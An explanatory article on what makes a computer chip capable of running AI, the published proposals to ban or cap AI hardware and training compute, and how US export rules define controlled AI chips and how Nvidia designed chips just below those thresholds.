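# Could AI-Capable Computer Chips Be Banned or Restricted Worldwide?

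## What makes a chip capable of running AI?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other recent AI. Companies run these chips by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, which cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. Google, Amazon and the Chinese firm Huawei design their own. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI.

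Because advanced AI depends on this hardware, some researchers and campaigners want states to restrict it by international agreement. Their proposals include ending production, capping the number of chips that anyone may hold without supervision, and requiring chips that cannot do forbidden work. Any such rule has to identify the chips that matter for advanced AI, which is difficult because almost any modern processor can run a neural network of some size. Processors differ in how large a network they can hold and how fast they can run it.

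### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, which may stand for a piece of text or a patch of an image, multiplies them by a grid of other numbers and adds up the results. The numbers in the grids are the network's parameters, and a large language model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A grid of numbers is a matrix, so the operation is matrix multiplication. Here is a very small case, with two inputs to a layer (the rows on the left) and four parameters (the grid in the middle):

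```
[ 2   3 ]     [ 1    4 ]     [ 17   2 ]
[ 1   0 ]  ×  [ 5   -2 ]  =  [  1   4 ]
```

The top-left answer combines the first row, 2 and 3, with the first column of parameters, 1 and 5. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 2×1 + 3×5 = 17. The top-right answer combines the same row with the second column, giving 2×4 + 3×(−2) = 2. The second row works the same way. The full calculation takes eight multiplications and four additions.

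None of the four answers depends on another, so a machine with enough circuits can work them all out at once. An ordinary central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores, which suit varied work done step by step. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small ones, which engineers first added to colour many pixels at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read AI scenario, gives this parallelism as the reason AI chips are so much more effective than CPUs for AI. Recent chips also include matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Nvidia calls its version a tensor core and says it multiplies two small matrices and adds up the results in a single instruction.

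Engineers count this work in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers, so the example above takes 12 FLOP. A chip's speed is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

Developers use the arithmetic for training and inference. Training sets the network's parameters. The network processes an example, an algorithm measures the error in the output and calculates a small adjustment to every parameter, and the cycle repeats over an enormous amount of data. Inference runs the finished network, for instance to answer a question, without changing the parameters.

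### Speed, memory and links

Four properties determine how useful a chip is for AI. The one manufacturers advertise is arithmetic speed, which depends heavily on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

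A chip's speed means little unless the precision is also given. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page advertises the company's top gaming card at "3352 AI TOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second. That figure assumes 4-bit numbers and sparsity, a feature that speeds up the work by skipping some of the zeros among the parameters. Nvidia's technical description of the same card gives 838 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, or 419 trillion if the card keeps its running totals at 32 bits instead of 16. All three figures are accurate, though the highest is eight times the lowest.

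A chip's memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold. A parameter stored at 8 bits takes up one byte, so a model with 8 billion parameters fills 8 gigabytes (GB) and one with a trillion parameters fills 1,000 GB. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 GB, so it can hold the smaller model, but the larger one would need at least 32 such cards.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can fetch those parameters, and it often matters more than arithmetic speed. In the worked example, two inputs shared four parameters, so the chip could fetch each parameter once and use it twice. Training and busy services with many users also handle many inputs together. In a single conversation, however, the model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest designs the chip must fetch every parameter again for each token. With the 8 GB model, a chip that fetches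 1,792 GB a second, as the RTX 5090 does, cannot exceed 224 tokens a second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison of Nvidia's two latest generations, makes the same distinction between extra FLOP/s, which raises throughput, and extra bandwidth, which helps with tasks that do little arithmetic per byte fetched, such as writing text with a long conversation held in memory.

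High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is designed to supply data to the processor quickly. Manufacturers stack the memory in layers and place it beside the processor, which makes the path for data shorter and wider. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI, and gaming cards don't use it.

The last property is the chip's link to other chips, which explains most of the difference between training a large model and running a small one. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, Rubin, performs at most 17.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. At that speed, one Rubin would take about 900 years to complete the run. Forty thousand of them, the number Nvidia assigns to a 100-megawatt facility, would take a little over eight days at their theoretical peak. The run would take longer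 in practice because no large installation sustains its peak.

If each chip trains on its own share of the data, the chips must pool their adjustments to the model's parameters before the next step. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the adjustments come to 16 GB. Sending them takes about 0.005 seconds over Rubin's dedicated link, rated at 3,000 GB a second, and 0.125 seconds over the general-purpose PCI Express connection in a gaming PC, rated at 128 GB a second. A training run repeats this exchange many thousands of times, and expensive chips stand idle while they wait. Larger models make the delays worse because they do not fit on one chip, so the chips must also pass results from layer to layer. Training also needs more memory than inference because the chips must store the adjustments and a record of earlier ones alongside the parameters.

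A small model fits on one chip, so running it requires no links between chips. A large model can need many linked chips even for inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumed racks of 72 chips wired together when it modelled the cost of serving Kimi K2.6, a leading open model.

### From the data centre to the desktop

The table compares five processors on these properties. The data-centre figures for Rubin and the H100, the reference chip, come from Nvidia. Nvidia lists the H100's speeds with sparsity, and its datasheet notes that they halve without it, so the table uses the halved figure. The laptop chip's speed is that of its neural processing unit (NPU), a small block of matrix circuits beside the ordinary cores, as listed by the hardware review site Notebookcheck. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon X2 Plus* gives the same 80 trillion operations a second for a cheaper model in the range.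 Such ratings conventionally refer to 8-bit whole numbers. The CPU row is a rough calculation based on 24 cores, about 5 billion cycles a second, 32 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers, and two channels of standard memory.

| Processor | Peak speed at 8 bits, without sparsity (trillion operations/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
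| Nvidia Rubin (data centre, 2026) | 17,500 | 8.8 | 288 GB HBM | 19,200 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (data centre, 2022) | 1,979 | 1 | 80 GB HBM | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | 838 | 0.42 | 32 GB graphics memory | 1,792 | 128 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme (laptop) | 80 | 0.04 | 128 GB, shared with the rest of the computer | 228 | no dedicated link |
| 24-core desktop CPU without a neural unit (estimate) | about 4, at 32 bits | under 0.01 | as much as the owner installs | about 100 | no dedicated link |

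The third column uses H100-equivalents, a common unit for fleets of mixed chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent as a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published its chip sales data in January 2026.

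The unit is convenient, but it describes only one of the four properties, at one precision. A Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s but has only 5.7 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 and, at 16 bits, about four times the speed. Counting operations can also understate what hardware does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and links, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The way chips are arranged also affects how much they can do. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Nvidia system that assigns the arithmetic-heavy part of inference to one group of GPUs and the memory-heavy part to another. This gets more out of the hardware without changing any chip's rated speed.

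No row of the table marks where AI capability begins. Speeds rise several thousandfold from the CPU to Rubin, but even a processor near the bottom can do useful work. According to Intel (2024), its Core Ultra desktop processors, which now include a neural unit, support language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3. The ranking of the chips also changes from column to column. The laptop chip has four times the memory of the gaming card, so it can hold a larger model, but it runs that model slowly. Any boundary therefore has to be chosen. The *Compute Forecast*, for example, set a minimum speed just below that of Nvidia's leading chip of 2021 and counted only chips above it.

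A consumer GPU, such as a gaming card, can substitute for a data-centre GPU up to a point. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer GPUs in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. One Rubin data-centre GPU already has about 21 times the peak 8-bit speed of an RTX 5090 gaming card, though peak speed is only a rough guide to training speed.

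### Five things a rule could restrict

"Banning AI chips" can mean restricting their manufacture, sale, uses, or built-in capabilities, or the number that one owner may hold. A proposal may combine some of these restrictions and omit others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, has drafted a treaty that does this. Under the treaty, according to its notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, member states could keep making AI chips and selling them to one another, provided that monitors can watch how the owners use them.

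Limits on chip production take effect earliest, at a few factories in a very concentrated supply chain. MIRI's notes treat a complete halt to AI chip production as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. The world would lose whatever benefits the unmade chips could have brought. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factories were making only other kinds of chip, and AI chips already in use would keep running.

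Sales limits have been used on AI chips longer than any other kind of restriction. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sales rules control where chips go but have little effect on how they are used afterwards. A customer abroad may not even need to receive the chips, since cloud companies rent out computing over the internet. MIRI's notes suggest that the treaty could stop non-members from renting computing this way if necessary.

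A restriction could cap how many chips one owner holds, because a single gaming card cannot train a frontier model but a hundred thousand data-centre chips perhaps can. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, about 33% to longer runs and about 27% to better chips. The cap could spare households and small laboratories entirely, but it would have to limit total computing power instead of the number of chips. Otherwise, an owner could make a fleet almost nine times as fast by replacing its H100s with the same number of Rubins.

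Rules on use forbid certain work, such as training above a given size, without restricting the hardware itself. Nvidia already has a private rule of this kind. According to IAPS, the licence for its consumer driver software prohibits running the cards in data centres. But matrix multiplication looks much the same whatever its purpose, so enforcing such rules requires some way to learn what the chips are computing.

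A design rule would instead require manufacturers to leave out or limit certain abilities. This too has a commercial precedent, since Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer GPUs, which encourages businesses to buy the more expensive data-centre products. But games now use the same matrix circuits as AI. A card that could do no training at all would lose the Neural Radiance Cache, a feature Nvidia describes for its current gaming cards, which trains tiny neural networks during play to estimate how light bounces around a scene.

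## Which bans and limits on AI hardware have been proposed?

Most of the best-known proposals would ban AI training above a certain size and regulate chips mainly to enforce that ban. None would outlaw AI chips as a first choice. The highest proposed limit on training is a thousand times the lowest. The proposals come from researchers and campaigners, and most respond to the fear that developers will build artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) before anyone knows how to control it.

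### An end to new AI chips

The strictest measure would be a worldwide ban on making AI chips, which MIRI keeps as a fallback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for MIRI, mentions the ban in its commentary but not in the agreement's articles. The articles have a narrower rule: production stops at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor and resumes once they can. The council that runs the agreement could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Members could then replace old chips and expand a little, but none could build a stockpile that would shorten its path to superintelligence after withdrawing.

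A complete ban might be quick to impose, because some parts of the supply chain have only one supplier. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. They cost about $400 million each, and sales of that size are much easier to trace than sales worth $40,000. But stopping ASML would only stop new machines, and chipmakers could keep using the ones they own unless the ban also closed their factories. Scher and colleagues also considered scrapping existing chips, but chose to keep them under supervision.

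### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommends would let states keep their AI chips but not train large models on them. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later. Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24, and not restrict smaller ones.

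The prohibition would cover training runs well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and better algorithms keep getting more out of the same amount of computing. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. They still call their numbers guesses that need further study.

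Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP because between 50 and 100 models had already passed the main limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, and the authors see no feasible way to stop people from using them, so they hope to prevent large modifications instead.

Before starting a run in the supervised range, a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, including runs above 10^24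 FLOP.

The rules on chips would make it possible to check compliance with the rules on training. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Based on the 8-bit speeds given earlier, matching 16 H100s would take about 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards, so the rule would affect almost no households.

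States would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into bigger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Monitored chips could keep running existing models such as ChatGPT. If inspectors could not establish what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

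The agreement would supervise its members and come close to banning AI chips for states that stay out. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would by default refuse to supply non-parties with AI chips or the equipment to make them. Other advanced chips could go to non-parties only with authorisation. The draft defines "advanced" as anything made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the main processor of any recent phone or laptop. Another article restricts research, including work on faster AI chips.

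Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for these measures does not exist. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

### Why 16 chips?

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes from a calculation about how long a small, unmonitored cluster would need to break the training rules. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of the H100's peak speed at 8 bits, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then give:

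```
16 × 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 0.5  =  1.58×10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58×10^16 FLOP/s  =  632,000 seconds       =  7.3 days
10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58×10^16 FLOP/s  =  63.2 million seconds  =  2 years
```

The chips would therefore take a week to reach the point where supervision should begin and two years to reach the banned level. At 16 bits they run at half the speed, so both times double. Using lower precision doesn't reduce the FLOP count, because the agreement counts every 8-bit operation in full.

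At this speed, 16 chips perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, enough to break the limit on post-training, and their owner would need no permission to hold them. The agreement would still make this illegal, but nobody would be monitoring the chips. Its authors accept some risk of this kind because they think that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far been harmless, and that what 16 chips can do in a realistic time is probably safe as long as algorithms do not improve much.

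Several owners might also pool their chips. Ten clusters of 16 chips, working together without any loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or have links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) a second in total. A connection at that limit would take about five seconds to send the 16 GB of adjustments for a model with 8 billion parameters, a thousand times longer than Rubin's dedicated link would take.

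A lower limit would shrink these gaps, but inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips, which is difficult even at 16. If Anyone Builds It, whose *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, mentions eight H100-equivalents as a possible revision. According to a note in the draft treaty, 16 is twice the number that the book had called clearly safe. Eight H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24.

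The treaty on the book's website has the same training limits as the later November agreement but looser procedures. A developer could treat 30 days of silence from the supervising agency as approval, while the November agreement requires the inspectors' written consent. A majority of a 15-member council would make most decisions, but the November agreement gives the United States and China a veto each.

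Both versions measure capacity in a way that may not work for newer chips. They define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or as 15,840 points of total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100's TPP is the same whichever precision is used, because halving the bits doubles the speed. On the newer Rubin chip, halving the bits from 16 to 8 more than doubles the speed. Two Rubins therefore count as nearly 18 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, which is over the limit, but only about eight at 16 bits. The drafts do not specify which precision to use.

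### Proposals with higher limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight published plans for enforcing international AI agreements. Only four included numbers: MIRI's, the "Pause Button" paper, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The last three would allow much larger training runs than MIRI's.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could temporarily halt all training above a threshold. It would combine production quotas and export controls with a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits built into the chips themselves. Many of these parts come from earlier work at MIRI. The authors, who include a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI, concede that some parts, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

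The threshold proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than MIRI's. A table by Koopmanschap and Barten lists it as a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 only as an example of a figure common in regulatory proposals, and describe it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may well give the intended meaning. Under the proposal, an expert panel would meet regularly and could lower the threshold whenever a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less computing.

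*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, has a much higher ceiling. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the plan would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. It would also ban computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, the peak of about 5,000 H100s at 8 bits, and require a licence from 10^17, or about 50 H100s. Developers would need a separate licence to modify a model to make it more capable, regardless of how much computing that took. The speed limit is the tighter of the two bans, because hardware running constantly at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations.

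Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published in an expanded form in 2025, proposes the same training cap as *A Narrow Path* but a speed limit ten times as high. Its chapter *How to not build AGI* calls for governments to prohibit any AI system that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would report anything above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used half of 10^27 FLOP, so it would have stayed below the training cap under both plans. Under the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, however, it would have taken more than a year and a half.

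Aguirre's speed cap could affect companies sooner than his cap on training. It equals the combined peak 8-bit speed of about 50,000 H100 chips or 5,700 Rubin chips. A 100-megawatt facility with 40,000 Rubins would reach about seven times the cap if all the chips worked for one AI system. Aguirre warns that as hardware gets faster, the rules will cover ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually single GPUs.

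Aguirre also counts FLOP more broadly than MIRI does. Under the rules in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, a model's total includes all the computing that went into its predecessors. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Aguirre would add the computing used to train the large model to the small model's total, so nobody could get under the cap by distilling a prohibited model into a smaller one. Versions that developers tried and discarded would not count.

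Under Aguirre's proposal, the United States would first ask companies to stop training runs that might exceed the cap, then negotiate with other states that host AI development or make advanced chips. Within about a year, any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s (about 500 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency would later take over part of the supervision, and members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to non-members.

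This plan depends on chips that can send reports about themselves and work only with permission. Aguirre thinks existing chips already have the features needed for a first version, but Scher and colleagues consider the security of current chips too limited and expect robust controls to take another two to five years to develop. This is why MIRI's agreement requires the owners of large clusters to place them where inspectors can reach them, while Aguirre hopes to rely mostly on remote reports.

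An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes the simplest form of a ban on use. States would agree on a computing limit and prohibit the development of any AI system that exceeds it. They would also prepare emergency plans and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the treaty.

The mildest rules only require developers to notify the government. According to Keep the Future Human, a 2023 US executive order required developers to register models above 10^26 FLOP. The government has since rescinded the order.

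Only MIRI's fallback proposal would ban new AI chips for everyone. MIRI's main agreement would prohibit large unmonitored clusters and most sales to non-parties, but its members could still make, buy and use AI chips. The Pause Button would limit how many chips factories make. *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* and the compute-cap treaty would ban certain uses, though the first two would also control the hardware to enforce those bans.

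| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training supervised, licensed or reported above (FLOP) | Limits on computing capacity | Would AI chips remain legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's fallback | as in the main agreement | as in the main agreement | no new AI chips | existing ones only |
| MIRI's main agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (Yudkowsky and Soares's book: 8) | yes for members; sales to non-parties normally refused |
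| Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | no figure | no figure | yes, with production quotas and export controls |
| *A Narrow Path* (figures from Koopmanschap and Barten) | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 | yes |
| Aguirre's plan (Keep the Future Human) | 10^27 | 10^25 | ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reports above 10^18 | yes, with built-in controls on large clusters |

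### Why the proposals target hardware

These plans respond to worries about what AI software might do, but nearly all their rules cover the hardware that produces it, mainly because software is so easy to copy. A finished model is a file that people can duplicate at almost no cost, send across a border in minutes and alter at will. No treaty could recall the copies people have already downloaded of models that exceed MIRI's limit.

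A chip is a physical object that only one owner can have at a time, and making another is extremely difficult. Keep the Future Human compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so controls on new supplies become more effective as old chips wear out. Their proposed agreement is stricter about chipmaking equipment because the machines can make new chips for many years. Selling this equipment, even to another member, would require the consent of every state on the governing council.

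Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML supplies. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Controls on chips can therefore begin with a handful of suppliers, whereas controlling AI software would require a government to watch everyone able to write or copy it. But this concentration may not last. Scher and colleagues point out that China is developing its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips.

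Regulators can also measure hardware before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing may reveal a dangerous model too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that people can only test for dangers they have thought of. An inspector can calculate the largest possible training run in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the time available, as in the 16-chip example. The result is only a rough guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability.

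Counting chips also requires deciding which chips to count. Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and left the definition to an annex that negotiators would have to write. In the meantime, their draft covers any chips that someone could set up to train or run AI, if their combined computing capacity exceeds the limit.

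## Can a law tell AI chips from other chips?

A law can identify the fastest AI chips by their specifications, but no published definition covers every chip useful for AI and excludes all others. The longest test so far is the US export rules, which have used numerical limits to define advanced AI chips since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits, and a year later the government rewrote the definition.

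Officials had been measuring computers for export control long before that. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced "millions of theoretical operations per second" with weighted teraFLOPS as the measure of performance. The bureau was following an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. The 2006 measure adds up the performance of a computer's processors, whereas the AI rules rate each chip separately.

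### How US rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the product of speed and bit length that MIRI's drafts also use. Here are the results, with speeds in trillions of operations per second, for an H100 data-centre chip and an RTX 5090 gaming card, each at two precisions:

```
H100       8 bits:    1,979 × 8   =  15,832
          16 bits:    989.5 × 16  =  15,832

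RTX 5090   4 bits:    1,676 × 4   =   6,704
           8 bits:      838 × 8   =   6,704
```

TPP removes much of the confusion in advertised speeds. The US formula ignores sparsity, which halves Nvidia's advertised figure for the RTX 5090 to 1,676. Multiplying that 4-bit speed by four gives the same TPP as multiplying the slower 8-bit speed by eight. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest counts. MIRI's drafts leave the choice of precision open, but under the US rule, officials would rate Nvidia's Rubin chip at 140,000 TPP or more, using its 8-bit speed rather than the lower 16-bit result.

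The United States now applies TPP to whole data centres as well. Under a rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That limit equals about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch of about 750 H100s or H200s. The two chips have the same TPP because their arithmetic speed is the same, even though the H200 has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and fetches data about 43% faster.

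A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid, because a manufacturer could make smaller chips and sell more of them. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. (The area includes only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors.) The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres and the RTX 5090's about 750:

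```
H100:       15,832 ÷ 814  =  19.4
RTX 5090:    6,704 ÷ 750  =   8.9
```

If Nvidia cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958 and a density of 19.4. The smaller chips would pass a TPP limit of 4,800 but fail a density limit of 5.92. Those are two of the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which sets out two classes of controlled chip:

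| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The November 2026 controls are still based on this entry in the export list, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

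By these numbers, the gaming card belongs in the same class as the H100, but the law makes an exception for chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres. Such chips need no licence under this entry if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, exporters may be able to ship them to China after notifying the government. Nvidia has also sold slower versions of its top gaming cards in China to stay under the limit.

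### How Nvidia stayed below the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB a second, not counting traffic to memory. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip in wide use, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB a second.

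Nvidia made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, by slowing the chip-to-chip links of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB a second without reducing their speed at AI arithmetic. The rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded its limits on both link speed and arithmetic speed, so Nvidia could sell the new chips without one.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered in 2022? | Covered in 2023? |
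|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | yes | yes |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | no | no |

The 2022 definition set no limit on a chip's arithmetic speed as long as its links to other chips were slow. Slow links hinder training, but engineers can work around them. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters, pooling 16 GB of adjustments takes about 0.018 seconds over the H100's links and 0.04 seconds over the H800's. Software can hide some of that delay by sending one set of results while the chip calculates the next. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

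The wording also caused trouble because it counted "operations" without defining them. Companies told the government that the term could include almost any data processing, and one asked whether a chip for a router or network switch might need a licence. Officials replied in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment. They agreed that the measure was ambiguous and introduced TPP in its present form, which counts only the multiply-and-add steps used in matrix multiplication.

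The 2023 rewrite also stopped counting the speed of links between chips, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips outside the old definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It added performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips, and created the less powerful class for chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large systems.

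Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside that class. Its TPP of 2,368 is below the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 that would have put it in the class despite its lower TPP. Nvidia kept the density low by using a processor the size of the H100's with much of its arithmetic circuitry disabled. The density rule still forced Nvidia to use silicon inefficiently, because a chip with a TPP near 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres to stay under 3.2. That is nearly as much silicon as an H100 has, for about 15% of the speed.

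This time the definition left out memory. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and reads from it at 4,000 GB a second, faster than the H100. With the 8 GB model used as an example earlier, it can generate at most 500 tokens a second for a single user, compared with about 419 on an H100. The H20 is poor for training but good for running finished models, which is called inference. Officials wrote the 2022 rule with training in mind, and inference has since become a much larger part of AI computing.

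The Bureau of Industry and Security's export list restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold by itself if it delivers more than 2 GB a second per square millimetre. The restriction doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy HBM alone could therefore get it without one by buying Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government had begun to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The government imposed this requirement through an instruction to Nvidia and did not change the published thresholds. By that summer it had agreed to grant licences.

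Very small and very old chips remain outside the thresholds. No density limit applies below a TPP of 1,600, so if an H100 were divided into ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, none of them would be controlled. They would work together more slowly than a single H100 because data would have to pass between them. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of 2.5, too low for either class. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, using about 3×10^23 FLOP. MIRI's agreement would require inspectors to approve a training run of that size.

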